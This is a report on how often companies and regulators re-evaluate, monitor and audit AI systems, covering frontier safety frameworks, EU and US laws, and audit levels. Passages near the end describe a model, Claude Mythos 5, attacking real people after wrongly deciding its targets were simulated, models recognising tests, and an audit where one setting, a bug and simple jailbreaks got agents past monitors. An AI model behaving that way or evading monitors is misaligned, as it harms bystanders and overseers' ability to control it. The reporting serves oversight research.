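The closest thing to a survey of these rules is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management. It examines twelve frameworks, including OpenAI's of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's of September 2025. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares the European and American legal rules as they stood in January 2026. The table lists the main intervals and triggers.

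| Framework or law | Fixed interval | What else calls for a new assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Risk Report every 3 to 6 months | A released model that is significantly more capable, or an internal one that is significantly riskier |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | None | Release of a frontier model; a much more capable agent, even if only staff use it; a significant change in how people can use an existing model |
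| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | "Regularly", with no number | A model with an exceptional increase in abilities |
| Microsoft | At least every 6 months | New models |
| Naver | Every 3 months | A sixfold increase in performance |
| EU Code of Practice | Every 6 months for a company's most capable models on the market, with exceptions | A material change in a model's abilities, for example through new tools |
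| SB 53 (California) | Summary of risks from internal use every 3 months; review of the framework every year | Release of a new frontier model; criteria that the company sets itself |

OpenAI and Google DeepMind used to publish numerical thresholds for when to evaluate a model again. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, called for evaluations whenever effective compute had more than doubled. Google DeepMind's, from May 2024, aimed for an evaluation at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model. Both companies dropped these thresholds from the 2025 versions.

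OpenAI's triggers probably lead to frequent testing of new models, because the company releases them often. They prompt less testing of older models that are still on sale, such as GPT-4.1, because neither a shift in such a model's behaviour nor a new elicitation technique would clearly count as a trigger. The framework also covers small updates that bring an unexpectedly large gain in ability, but OpenAI can discover such a gain only by testing, so this trigger depends on quick tests that the company runs anyway.

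Google DeepMind uses a version of Anthropic's old buffer. It runs "early warning evaluations" with an alert threshold low enough that a model should not reach a dangerous level before the next round. Tying the threshold to the interval between rounds is sound, but without a published interval, outsiders can't check whether the threshold is low enough.

The EU's Code relies more on triggers than the American laws do. Companies that sign it agree to evaluate a model throughout its life, at points they define by factors such as training compute, inference compute (the computing power the model uses to answer), or the tools it can use. They must also update their report to the AI Office if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" their case for the model's safety. Kwon and Casper think triggers address the problem more directly than a fixed schedule,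 since they follow changes in what the model can do. But the company decides whether a change is material. The six-month interval limits that freedom somewhat, although a company can skip the update if the model has not changed, or if it will release a more capable one within a month.

California's three-month interval is the shortest in any of these laws, but it applies to reports rather than tests. Every three months, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, unless it tells the office in writing that it has chosen another reasonable schedule. The law does not limit how old the underlying tests may be, and the office does not receive the test data or a description of the methods. New York's RAISE Act has nearly the same provisions.

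Both states also require large developers to review their risk assessments before they release a frontier model or "use it extensively internally". Neither defines "extensively", which could refer to the number of employees who use the model, the hours it runs, or how much the company relies on its work. Kwon and Casper point out that a model can go from an experiment to a tool that everyone depends on without being deployed on any particular day. It is then unclear when a review required before deployment is due.

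### Small changes that add up

A company can also stay below every trigger by changing its system in small steps. Suppose it tests again only when an update raises effective compute by at least 20 per cent over the previous version. Ten updates of 15 per cent each would never trigger a test, but together they would multiply effective compute by about 4 (1.15 to the tenth power), as much as Anthropic's old policy allowed between two evaluations.

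Whether a series of small updates triggers a new evaluation depends on which version the company uses for comparison. If it compares each update with the last version it tested, two increases of 15 per cent exceed the limit, because together they make 32 per cent. Anthropic applied its fourfold rule this way, counting from the last model that had gone through a full assessment.

Kwon and Casper describe how the same thing could happen under the current laws. A company assesses an internal system in January. In February its staff fine-tune the system daily, connect it to new tools and give it a larger part in their work. By March it may be able to do far more than in January, but if the company has judged each change immaterial, it has not had to disclose any of them. When the quarterly summary is due, the state learns only what the company chooses to include.

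They argue that the problem is worse inside a company than outside. Customers want a product that behaves the same from week to week, which forces the developer to release distinct versions. Employees can tolerate constant change. They can also make several variants of one tested model that then develop separately, or connect models that nobody has tested together. The rapid succession of versions of Cursor's Composer suggests that this contrast is less sharp than it was.

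The February example is hypothetical. Kwon and Casper argue from the wording of the rules and do not show that any company has avoided a test in this way. A company could do so without acting in bad faith. An engineer who approves the seventh small change of the month may think it is harmless because she compares it only with the sixth.

Percentages don't help when changes can't be measured on a single scale, as when the retailer adds a sentence to the system prompt, updates the returns policy and raises the refund limit by €10. The retailer could instead count changes of any kind and run a full evaluation after every tenth one. Ten would be an arbitrary number, but the engineer would no longer have to judge each change separately.

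### How the frameworks score

Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent.

One of SaferAI's criteria was how often a company promises to evaluate. Anthropic, the only company to set both a time interval and a factor for growth in computing power, scored 100 per cent. Naver, a South Korean internet company, scored 90 per cent. Seven of the twelve companies scored 10 per cent or less because they did not commit to a regular schedule. METR's count was more favourable, at nine of twelve, because it included any framework that deals with the subject, while SaferAI looked for a definite commitment.

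SaferAI gave Anthropic a perfect score for the policy with the fourfold and six-month rules, which Anthropic replaced while the study was being finished. The new policy would probably score lower by the same standard, since it sets fixed dates for reports and has no factor for computing power.

Scores were also low on two related criteria. Seven of the twelve companies scored 10 per cent or less on whether they take account of improvements made after training. Microsoft did better because it gives such improvements as the reason for its six-monthly evaluations. G42, a technology company from Abu Dhabi, promises internal reports on its capability evaluations at least every six months. Ten companies scored 10 per cent or less on watching for changes outside the model, such as more skilled attackers or cheaper ways to bring out its abilities. This is a gap in their lists of triggers, because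 such changes may make a previously safe model unsafe.

SaferAI scored the companies' written commitments, and a company might test more often than it promises. Companies also score higher for definite commitments, whether or not those commitments are wise. A company with a strict three-month rule and poor tests would score well on frequency, but by the delay formula it might find faults no sooner than a company with a longer interval and better tests.

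### Matching the test to the change

The laboratories' rules mostly cover when to reassess a whole model. An ordinary company more often needs to know which of its many small test results it can still use. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes a method for this and applies it to a hypothetical customer-service agent that pays refunds, much like the retailer's assistant.

Srivastava separates four activities that companies often treat as one.

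| Activity | When it happens | What the company learns |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar review | When a result or an approval reaches its expiry date | Whether the evidence and the approval are still current |
| Continuous monitoring | From constantly to monthly, depending on the risk | Whether a warning sign has passed a set limit |
| Scheduled challenge | Monthly to yearly | Whether safeguards and alarms still work when someone deliberately causes a failure |
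| Reassessment after an event | After a change, an incident, a near miss or an extension of the system's powers | Whether particular results still hold |

If the retailer's refund alarm has been silent for three months, there may have been no wrongful refunds, or the alarm may be broken. Monitoring alone won't show which is true, but the retailer can challenge the alarm by sending a batch of fake wrongful refunds through a test copy of the system and seeing whether anyone responds.

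To decide when to reassess a system, the company records which parts of the system each test result depends on, and how strongly. When a part changes, the company looks up what to do.

| How much the result depends on the part | Very small change | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critically | Review | Retest | Discard the result |
| Moderately | Nothing | Review | Retest |
| Slightly | Nothing | Nothing | Review |

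"Review" means a person confirms that the result still holds. "Retest" means the company may not base any new decision on the result until it reruns the test, though it may keep the system running until a set deadline. In Srivastava's example, a very small edit to the prompt affects none of the four recorded results. After a major change to the model, the company discards one result, retests another, reviews a third and keeps the fourth. If nobody has recorded what a result depends on, every change except a very small one requires a retest.

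The table has the weakness described above, because a long series of very small changes may never lead to a retest. Srivastava acknowledges this and advises companies to set a limit on accumulated change, but does not propose a figure.

Nobody has yet tested whether the method improves decisions. Srivastava published it in November 2026 as an independent researcher, invented all the data in the example, and describes the intervals as illustrative defaults for each company to adjust. The paper lists seven hypotheses for others to test, including whether teams can keep such records at an acceptable cost. A small company with dozens of tests and a prompt that changes every week may not be able to.

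### A schedule for an ordinary company

Ordinary companies have little official guidance on when to re-evaluate an AI system. American banks had yearly model reviews, but regulators replaced the 2011 guidance in April 2026, and Srivastava notes that the new version leaves out generative and agentic AI. A bank deciding how often to test its chatbot therefore has about as little guidance as a retailer.

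A company can sensibly start by rating each of the system's tasks separately, because the same assistant can be harmless in one conversation and dangerous in the next. Srivastava rates the harm a failure could cause, ignoring any safeguards. The company then tests more often if many people are exposed, if it has not shown that its safeguards work, or if the harm could happen before anyone notices. The table applies this to the retailer. The intervals are Srivastava's defaults, and the tasks and ratings are illustrative.

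| What the assistant does | Check of warning signs | Review by a person | Retest of safeguards | Longest approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives directions to one small showroom | Monthly | Yearly | Yearly | 365 days |
| Pays refunds under a spending limit that the retailer has tested | Weekly | Every 3 months | Every 6 months | 365 days |
| Pays refunds under a spending limit that nobody has tested | Daily | Monthly | Every 3 months | 180 days |
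| Answers questions about whether a cot is safe | Daily | Weekly | Monthly | 90 days |

The refund tool appears twice because the retailer can use a longer interval if it shows that its spending limit works. The limit has to be in ordinary software outside the model, so that a customer can't talk the assistant out of it. Cot safety needs the shortest intervals because a wrong answer could hurt a child, and a parent who believes it will not complain until it is too late.

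When losses are purely financial, the retailer can use the delay formula to check a testing interval. Suppose a fault causes 20 wrongful refunds a day of €40 each, and each test has an 80 per cent chance of catching it. Six-monthly tests would take 4.5 months on average to find the fault, at a cost of about €110,000 in refunds. Three-monthly tests would halve the delay and save about €55,000. If such a fault occurs once every two years, the two extra tests a year are worth running as long as each costs less than about €13,500. Monitoring might detect this many wrongful refunds sooner, which would make the extra tests worth less.

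The retailer also needs a list of triggers that its staff can easily recognise. It might include a new tool, a higher spending limit, a new group of customers, any incident, and any notice from the laboratory that it will retire or redirect the model. To catch unannounced changes, the retailer could send a few dozen of its test messages every week and run the full set if the results change. One named person should keep the list and have the authority to delay a launch until the tests are done, so that the decision doesn't fall to whoever is responsible for the launch date.

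Removing a task sometimes takes less work than testing it. The retailer could have the assistant pass every question about cot safety to a trained employee. The retailer would still have to test that the assistant does so, but this is much easier than judging whether the assistant's safety advice is right. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the assistant misses fewer than one such question in a hundred, the retailer would need 299 test messages with no misses.

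## Monitoring between evaluations

Even with a good schedule, a company spends most of the year between evaluations. If the furniture retailer tests its assistant in January and July, only monitoring can catch a February fault before July. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, writes in its introductory *Technical primer* (2026) that monitoring can reveal that a system is making mistakes, attempting unauthorised actions or pursuing a strategy that nobody approved. A detection can then trigger an automatic safeguard or bring in a person. AISI adds that many of the techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood.

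### What the company records

Monitoring starts with a log. For each conversation, the retailer's software would store the time, the text, the model and system prompt versions, every tool use and every filter decision. Without the version numbers, nobody could trace a change in behaviour to its cause, which is why the shift in GPT-4.1 remains unexplained. The retailer should also record what happened next, such as a complaint or a human agent reversing a refund. Vadlamani and colleagues warn that in real use the right answer may become known late or not at all.

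Some of the causes lie outside the company. In *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) drew 43 requirements from 74 studies on whether AI systems keep working when conditions change, and asked 128 practitioners to rate them. Their comments led to one more requirement, about components that someone else controls. For the retailer, this would mean logging the laboratory's faults and version changes as well as its own.

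Vadlamani and colleagues also use six categories of monitoring from NIST, the American standards agency. These cover whether the system does its job, whether the surrounding infrastructure works, how people interact with the system, safety and security, compliance with rules, and large-scale effects on society. Refund counts and error messages cover only the first two. To monitor how people interact with the assistant, the retailer might record how often its human agents approve a suggested refund without opening the order.

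### Filters, samples and daily questions

Automatic filters check every message as it passes. Most are classifiers, small models trained to sort messages into acceptable and suspicious ones, and they can block a message or flag it for later review. Agents, which carry out long tasks with tools, need closer attention. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a typical arrangement in which a second advanced model reviews the agent's actions and written reasoning and can stop the agent before it does harm. Vadlamani and colleagues ask who audits the reviewing model in such cases.

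People then read a random sample of conversations, which is slower but can reveal problems that nobody built a filter for. If 1 per cent of the retailer's conversations contain a wrongful refund and an employee reads 100 a week, she has a 63 per cent chance of finding one in the first week and an 87 per cent chance within two. Random samples work badly for rare tasks. If one conversation in a thousand is about cot safety, the 100 she reads each week will usually include none. But the assistant has 20,000 conversations a day, so only about 20 would be about cot safety, and someone could read them all.

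Every night the software also sends the assistant the same 50 test messages. Customers' questions vary with the season and the latest sale, but these messages stay the same, so a lasting change in the results points to a change in the system.

Outsiders find some of the remaining problems. In a summary last updated in July 2026, Anthropic describes a form for reporting security weaknesses, an address where users can report safety problems, and bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding weaknesses. Some bounties cover its classifiers. The company also revises its classifiers and usage policy in response to how people use its models. The summary gives no sample sizes or alarm levels, so outsiders can't judge how thorough the monitoring is.

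User reports are useful only if the company can tell when it is getting an unusual number of complaints, which Anthropic failed to do in August 2025. The retailer could sort complaints by subject and compare each week's count with the same week a year earlier.

### From an alarm to a new evaluation

Suppose the assistant usually pays about 40 refunds an hour and the retailer has set an alarm at 80. One Tuesday afternoon the hourly count reaches 95.

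1. The software stops automatic refunds and passes the requests to human agents.
2. An employee reads the conversations behind the refunds. A faulty batch of sofas would be an innocent explanation, but she finds that many customers mentioned a death in the family and were not owed anything.
3. Her team writes 100 test messages with variations on this story and runs them on a copy of the system, first with the current system prompt and then with last month's.
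4. The team fixes the fault, runs the original 500 messages and the 100 new ones, and switches refunds back on. The new messages stay in the set.

The third step is the new evaluation, which is needed because the live conversations can't show what caused the problem. The prompt may have changed in the same week that the story spread among customers, and only a test under controlled conditions can separate their effects.

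The retailer also has to choose the level that triggers each alarm. Suppose the assistant fails an average of 2 of the 50 nightly messages because its replies vary by chance, and a fault raises that average to 5.

| Alarm level | False alarms per year | Average time to notice the fault |
|---|---|---|
| 5 failures in a night | 18 | 1.8 nights |
| 6 failures | 5 | 2.6 nights |
| 7 failures | 1 | 4.4 nights |

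The engineers who answer false alarms will tend to prefer the highest level, although the delay harms customers. A few areas have an outside standard. American employment guidelines include a four-fifths rule, which treats a hiring process as suspect if it selects one group at less than 80 per cent of the rate of the most successful group. Vadlamani and colleagues cite this rule as an example of a measurable standard, and note that safety is much less well defined. Companies therefore mostly set their own levels. A sensible arrangement is for the manager who answers for the harm to set the level in writing before launch, and for engineers to need her agreement to raise it.

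### What a clean sample can prove

The earlier estimate that no failures in 500 trials allows an error rate of up to 0.6 per cent comes from a short calculation, which also applies to samples of live traffic. If a fraction p of conversations fail, the chance that n random conversations contain no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit at 95 per cent confidence is the value of p for which this chance is 5 per cent:

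(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

The table applies this to a service with a million conversations a day.

| Conversations read, with no failures | Highest failure rate still plausible | Failures per day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

A team that reads 3,000 conversations and finds nothing wrong has therefore not ruled out 1,000 failures a day. The true number may be far lower, but the team can't tell from this sample.

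The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise every failure they read. If they notice only 80 per cent, the limit for 3,000 conversations rises to 0.125 per cent, or 1,250 failures a day. Reviewers are especially likely to miss plausible wrong answers, such as bad advice about a cot.

### Rare and severe harms

Suppose a service handles a million conversations a day, and one in a million ends in serious injury, or about one person a day. A team that reads 3,000 random conversations every day would take about 11 months on average to find its first case, and by then more than 300 people would have been hurt. To show that the rate is below one in a million, the team would have to read three million conversations without finding a case. At two minutes each, that would take 100,000 hours, a year of full-time work for more than 50 people.

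A filter makes harmful conversations much easier to find. Suppose 10 of the day's million conversations are harmful, and a classifier flags 1 per cent of all traffic, including 9 of the 10. Reviewers who read 3,000 of the 10,000 flagged conversations each day would find nearly three harmful ones a day. If they read 3,000 conversations chosen at random from all traffic each day instead, they would find about one a month.

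However, more than 99.9 per cent of the flagged conversations are harmless. If the company blocked them all, it would turn away almost 10,000 innocent users to stop nine harmful conversations. It could instead run a slower, more accurate check on only the flagged conversations. It would still need to read some conversations at random, because a classifier finds only the kinds of harm its makers thought of.

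Some harms, such as help with a biological weapon, are so severe that a company can't accept even one case. Monitoring may find the conversation too late, and having no known cases is weak evidence that none will happen. So the company has to rely more on evaluations in which testers try to bring out the dangerous ability, and on safeguards that act before the model's answer reaches the user.

### When a model recognises a test

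Evaluations are less reliable if a model can tell that it is being tested. Volkswagen had to program its cars to detect emissions tests, but a language model may work out from the details of a task that the situation is artificial.

If a model recognises 90 per cent of test messages and behaves perfectly whenever it does, only 300 of 3,000 test messages measure its ordinary behaviour. A result with no failures would appear to limit the failure rate to 0.1 per cent, but the real limit would be 1 per cent. Running more tests of the same kind would help less than it seems. A random sample of real conversations would avoid the problem, unless the model also mistook those for tests.

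Models do sometimes make that mistake. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity evaluations, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test, by tampering with software that others rely on. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5.

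Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even when the model apparently recognised that nothing was real. The July incident supports them, since the model mistook real targets for simulated ones.

Live evidence therefore becomes more valuable as models get better at recognising tests, but it may also become harder to collect. In December 2026, AISI reported that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor were weakening in the models it tests before release. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that some were weakening faster than they had expected.

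An ordinary company can partly remedy this by making its tests more like real use. The retailer could take real conversations from its logs, remove the personal details and use them as test messages. It could also compare the failure rate in its evaluations with the rate in its live samples. If the assistant does much better in the evaluations, the test messages are probably too easy or recognisable as tests.

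### The European monitoring duty

The European Union legally requires monitoring of high-risk AI systems, which include those used in hiring, education and law enforcement. The EU AI Act's chapter *Post-Market Monitoring, Information Sharing and Market Surveillance* makes the provider responsible. The provider is the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it into use under its own name. The retailer's refund assistant would probably not count as high-risk, but a tool the retailer built to rank job applicants would.

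The provider must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime and check whether the system still meets the Act's requirements. Some of this data comes from the organisations that use the system. Where relevant, the provider must also examine how the system interacts with other AI systems. The effort should be proportionate to the risk. The Act does not set sample sizes or alarm levels. Police forces do not have to share sensitive operational data, so a provider may have the least information about some of the most serious uses.

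A written plan must set out how the monitoring works. The European Commission was supposed to adopt a binding template for these plans by February 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, replaced the binding template with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. Companies that already monitor their products under other EU safety laws can add the AI requirements to their existing plans.

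Sources differ slightly on when the monitoring duty starts. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* and *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, both give the postponed dates for high-risk systems: 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, instead lists the duty as in force since 2 August 2026 for some regulated products. This reading is possible because the amended law postpones the definition of a high-risk system and the requirements for them without mentioning the article on monitoring. The later dates are more convincing, since a provider can hardly monitor compliance with requirements that don't yet apply.

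The duty will not apply to many older systems, because the high-risk rules cover a system put on the market before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A hiring tool that a private company starts selling in November 2027 could go without legally required monitoring for years, even if its users or the job market change completely. The provider would have to decide whether switching to a new version of a rented model counts as a significant design change.

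### The cost to privacy

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages, and strangers may read some of this when a company monitors conversations. Even a small sample reaches many people over time. If a company reads 3,000 out of a million conversations each day, someone who has one conversation a day has about a two-in-three chance of having at least one read within a year.

Companies can reduce the intrusion by using software for most of the checking, removing names before anyone reads a conversation, limiting access and deleting the text after a set time. Each of these measures makes faults harder to find. If the retailer deletes everything after 30 days, it can't trace a fault that began four months before a six-monthly test found it. It could delete the text but keep the version numbers, tool calls and refund amounts, which reveal much less about the customer.

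Anthropic treats customers' content as confidential and lets them opt out of having it used to train models. Opting out doesn't by itself prevent monitoring, because a company can check a conversation without training on it.

Checking for discrimination is harder. Testing whether a hiring tool disadvantages an ethnic group, for example, requires knowing the applicants' ethnicity, which European law treats as especially sensitive. The July 2026 regulation extends a narrow exception for such checks to all AI systems. A company may use this data if the check is strictly necessary and anonymised or artificial data would not be enough. The company must restrict access to the data, not share it with anyone else, and delete it once the bias is corrected or the storage period ends, whichever comes first.

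Anthropic can't sample some conversations afterwards because its "zero data retention" setting prevents it from storing their content. It applies this setting where possible when outside organisations test its models. Live filters can still check messages as they pass, but any later review depends on records that the customer keeps.

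## Internal and external audits

A company's directors rarely read test records or logs. They get a summary, usually from the people who ran the tests, and they need an audit to find out whether the summary is accurate. The auditor may be an employee from another part of the company or an outsider. An audit's value depends on which claim the auditor checks and how much the company lets her see.

### One claim from start to finish

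Suppose the furniture retailer's directors commission an audit of the claim that wrongful refunds occur in fewer than one conversation in a hundred. The auditor begins with the wording. The assistant has about 20,000 conversations a day and pays about 960 refunds. If 30 of those refunds are wrongful, the error rate is 0.15 per cent of conversations but 3.1 per cent of refunds. The team's claim would be true but could mislead the directors. The directors therefore ask the auditor to check a stricter claim, that fewer than one refund in a hundred is wrongful.

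She then asks for access to the payment records, the conversation logs, the version history of the system prompt and a test copy of the assistant. The payment records are especially useful because the assistant's team doesn't keep them. If she worked from the team's own list of refunds, she would miss any that the team had left out.

The auditor draws 400 refunds at random from the payment records, reads the conversations and compares each one with the returns policy in force that day. In 12 cases, or 3 per cent, the retailer owed the customer nothing. Allowing for chance, the true rate is probably between 1.5 and 5 per cent, so the stricter claim is false. She also finds that nobody had noticed because the team's count skipped refunds under €20. Her written finding gives the claim, the evidence, the likely size of the error and its cause.

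The team corrects its count and changes the system prompt, and a named manager signs for both by a set date. The auditor then draws a new sample from refunds paid after the change. If she finds one wrongful refund among 400, she can't confirm the claim, because the true rate could be as high as 1.2 per cent. She would need a sample of about 475 refunds with no more than one wrongful. Without this test, the directors would know only that the team had promised to fix the problem.

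### Models, safeguards and conduct

An auditor can examine a model, a safeguard around it, or whether the company followed its own rules. Each needs different evidence, and a good result on one gives little reason to expect a good result on the others.

| Subject of the audit | Typical claim | Main evidence | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The model can't give a novice meaningful help with a biological weapon | The auditor's own tests, and repeats of the developer's | Staff may be using a more capable version |
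| Safeguard | Our monitors catch AI agents that misbehave | Attempts to get past the monitors, and records of what they cover | Nobody may act on the alarms |
| Conduct | We ran every evaluation our policy requires before release | Dated records, minutes of decisions, interviews with staff | The policy may ask for too little |

In March 2026 METR audited part of the software that monitors Anthropic's internal agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how one METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat it. By changing a single setting, the tester could make an agent's activity look as if it came from outside Claude Code, which made the monitors much less likely to check it. A bug also hid the work of subagents, which are agents that other agents start. Simple jailbreaks, which are messages written to get a model to break its rules,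 reliably got past the monitors, even when METR had warned them about the attack.

Anthropic acted quickly on some of the serious findings. METR's public account does not mention any test of what happens after an alarm, so it supports conclusions about detection but not response.

An audit of conduct is more a matter of checking records. The three-day delay that Anthropic disclosed in 2024 is typical of the lapses such an audit can find, since the auditor only has to compare the date of the evaluation with the deadline. That comparison would not show whether the late evaluations were any good.

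### What internal auditors add

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), by Raji, Smart and colleagues, most of them then at Google, describes the best-known procedure for auditing an AI system from inside the company. The auditors set out what the product is for and whom it might harm, map who is building it and how, collect the documents, test the product, and then decide with the team what to change. The paper applies the procedure to two invented products, a photo booth that detects smiles and a tool for screening reports of child abuse. The procedure is meant to find problems before launch, when a company can still change the design cheaply. It was a considerable advance, but it deals mainly with one product at a time and is less useful to a company that updates dozens of models after release.

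Jonas Schuett of GovAI examined risk management across the whole company in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023). In many large companies outside AI, the people who build a product manage its risks day to day, and risk specialists advise and check them. Both groups answer to the same executives. Internal auditors check the work of both and report to the board of directors, usually through its audit committee.

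Unlike a safety team, an internal auditor reports directly to the directors. The retailer's manager dropped the messages about a death in the family because she had a launch date to meet. A safety specialist who objected might well report to the executive who set that date. An internal auditor could compare the old set of messages with the new one and report the difference to the directors. This works only if the directors also decide the auditor's pay and whether she keeps her job.

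Schuett expects internal auditors to find practices that don't work, give the board a more accurate picture of the risks, and serve as a contact for whistleblowers. He also notes that audits slow a company down, that senior managers can capture the auditors, and that the benefit depends on the auditors' ability to spot bad practices. He bases his case on the experience of other industries and does not measure whether internal audit makes AI developers safer.

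An internal audit team can't replace the safety team that designs the tests and safeguards, because auditors who designed them would later be checking their own work. The audit team also does little for the public, who rarely see its reports and have no particular reason to trust a company's employees.

### What outside evaluators could see

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed outside checks on AI developers as of December 2025. Most evaluators had the same access as ordinary customers. They tested a model once, often under a confidential contract, and companies frequently changed their systems afterwards without inviting the evaluators back. Developers had considerable influence over when evaluators worked, what they examined and what they published. Few evaluators looked at how a company made its decisions.

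Even with this limited access, government institutes in Britain and the United States found safety problems before release, and the developers fixed them.

Brundage and colleagues want something much closer to a financial audit. Under their definition of frontier AI auditing, a third party with deep and secure access to non-public information rigorously checks a developer's safety and security claims, and assesses its systems and practices against relevant standards. Several work for organisations that test AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, and would gain from more demand for such work, but they also know better than most where current arrangements fall short.

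Much of their argument concerns what they call abstraction errors, in which an auditor correctly assesses what she examined but draws the wrong conclusion about the company. The company may show her its safest product while running a riskier one internally, or loosen a filter the week after she leaves. A model that is safe in a chat window may be unsafe once someone connects it to tools. The public product may be well protected while the model's weights are stored on a poorly guarded server, where a thief could copy them and run the model without safeguards.

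Brundage and colleagues conclude that auditors should assess the whole company, including its computing hardware and management. They propose that audits cover misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and harms that develop through people's interactions with AI systems, such as emotional dependence. They accept that one audit firm may need subcontractors to cover all of this.

### Four levels of assurance

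Since few audits could cover all of this, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | Length | What the auditor can see | What the auditor does | Feasible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model and its reasoning, with filters on or off; some internal documents | Runs private tests for dangerous abilities, tries some attacks, interviews key staff | Yes, with early trials already done |
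| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the model's internal workings; samples of training logs; safety documents, decisions and past incidents | Repeats some of the company's evaluations, attacks the system at length, interviews staff in several departments | Forecast for early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, with detailed logs | Investigates any area of concern | Not yet |
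| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Everything needed to understand the company's systems, hardware and management | Looks for active attempts to deceive | Not yet |

The largest difference is between AAL-2 and AAL-3. At the first two levels, an auditor can find honest mistakes but has to trust much of what the company tells her, while at the upper two she tries to rule out fraud. If a company gave its auditor a better-behaved model than the one its customers use, she might never notice at AAL-1. At AAL-2, she would compare statistical signatures of the two models and could catch a crude substitution. To find a training run that the company had hidden altogether, she would need to account for its computing power and ask what the missing part was used for.

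A high assurance level (AAL) means the auditor has good grounds for her conclusion, even if she concludes that the company's safeguards are terrible. Customers might easily misread "AAL-3" as a safety rating, much as people take clean accounts as proof that a company is healthy.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier developers and AAL-2 as an early goal for the most advanced ones. They count METR's review of Anthropic's first sabotage risk report among the first AAL-1 audits. The March 2026 pilot at Anthropic is harder to place on the scale, because any single level would overstate either its depth or its limits. METR's tester had closer access to live systems than AAL-1 calls for, but spent only three weeks there and examined only part of one safeguard.

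### A different frequency for each claim

Brundage and colleagues ask for "living assessments, not stale PDFs". An auditor would list the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding would lapse automatically if any of them stopped being true. The retailer's auditor might write that her result applies to the current system prompt and a refund limit of €50. If an employee then raises the limit to €80, the finding expires that day, even if the next audit is ten months away.

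How often to check then depends on how quickly the subject changes.

| Claim | When the auditor checks it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes decisions, and whether staff take safety seriously | At set intervals, in depth | The safety officer can stop a launch |
| A new release is safe enough, or the company has fixed the cause of an incident | After the event | The new model has been through every required test |
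| The product still runs with the settings that the auditor examined | Continuously, by software | The filter is switched on for all customers |

Audits of a whole company need several schedules because some safeguards change faster than others. Checking once a year who can stop a launch is probably enough, unless the company reorganises, but a yearly check on a filter is close to useless because an engineer can switch the filter off in a minute. A single date on the cover of the report would mislead readers about how current most of its findings are.

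If continuous checks rely on the company's own software to report that the filter is on, the auditor depends on the company again. She has to test that software from time to time, as the retailer tests its alarm by sending fake wrongful refunds through it.

### Evaluators who stay inside

Charnock and colleagues go further and argue that outside evaluators should have a permanent place in AI companies' offices. They would have access similar to that of an employee who assesses risks, including to live systems, internal documents and conversations with staff. They would start by examining the monitoring of internal agents, the restrictions on those agents, and whether models pick up bad tendencies during training. They would publish a detailed report at least every three months.

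Working on site has advantages over connecting remotely. METR described the setting that hid agents from Anthropic's monitors as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without knowledge of the company's infrastructure. An on-site evaluator can question the engineer who wrote the code, attend the meeting where managers discuss an alarm, and notice when the engineer's account differs from the managers'. Sensitive material can also stay on the company's own computers.

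Keeping auditors permanently on site also shortens the delay in finding faults. By the earlier formula, a yearly audit that catches 80 per cent of faults takes nine months on average to find one. A resident team that makes a quick check every month and catches half would take six weeks. These rates are invented, and a resident team could miss the same fault every month if it lacked the right test. But monitoring systems at the laboratories change constantly, so auditors who visit once a year face an unfamiliar system each time.

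Four people contributed to both papers, and the proposals have much in common. For example, AAL-3 also involves several years of continuous oversight. The main difference is the starting point. Brundage and colleagues would begin with limited audits that many developers could accept, then raise the level. Charnock and colleagues would put people inside the leading companies now to examine a narrow set of risks, then widen the scope. The second approach looks better for agents that a laboratory uses internally, because an evaluator with access only to the public product can't examine them. Broader audits are still needed to check a company's many other claims.

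### The nuclear and banking precedents

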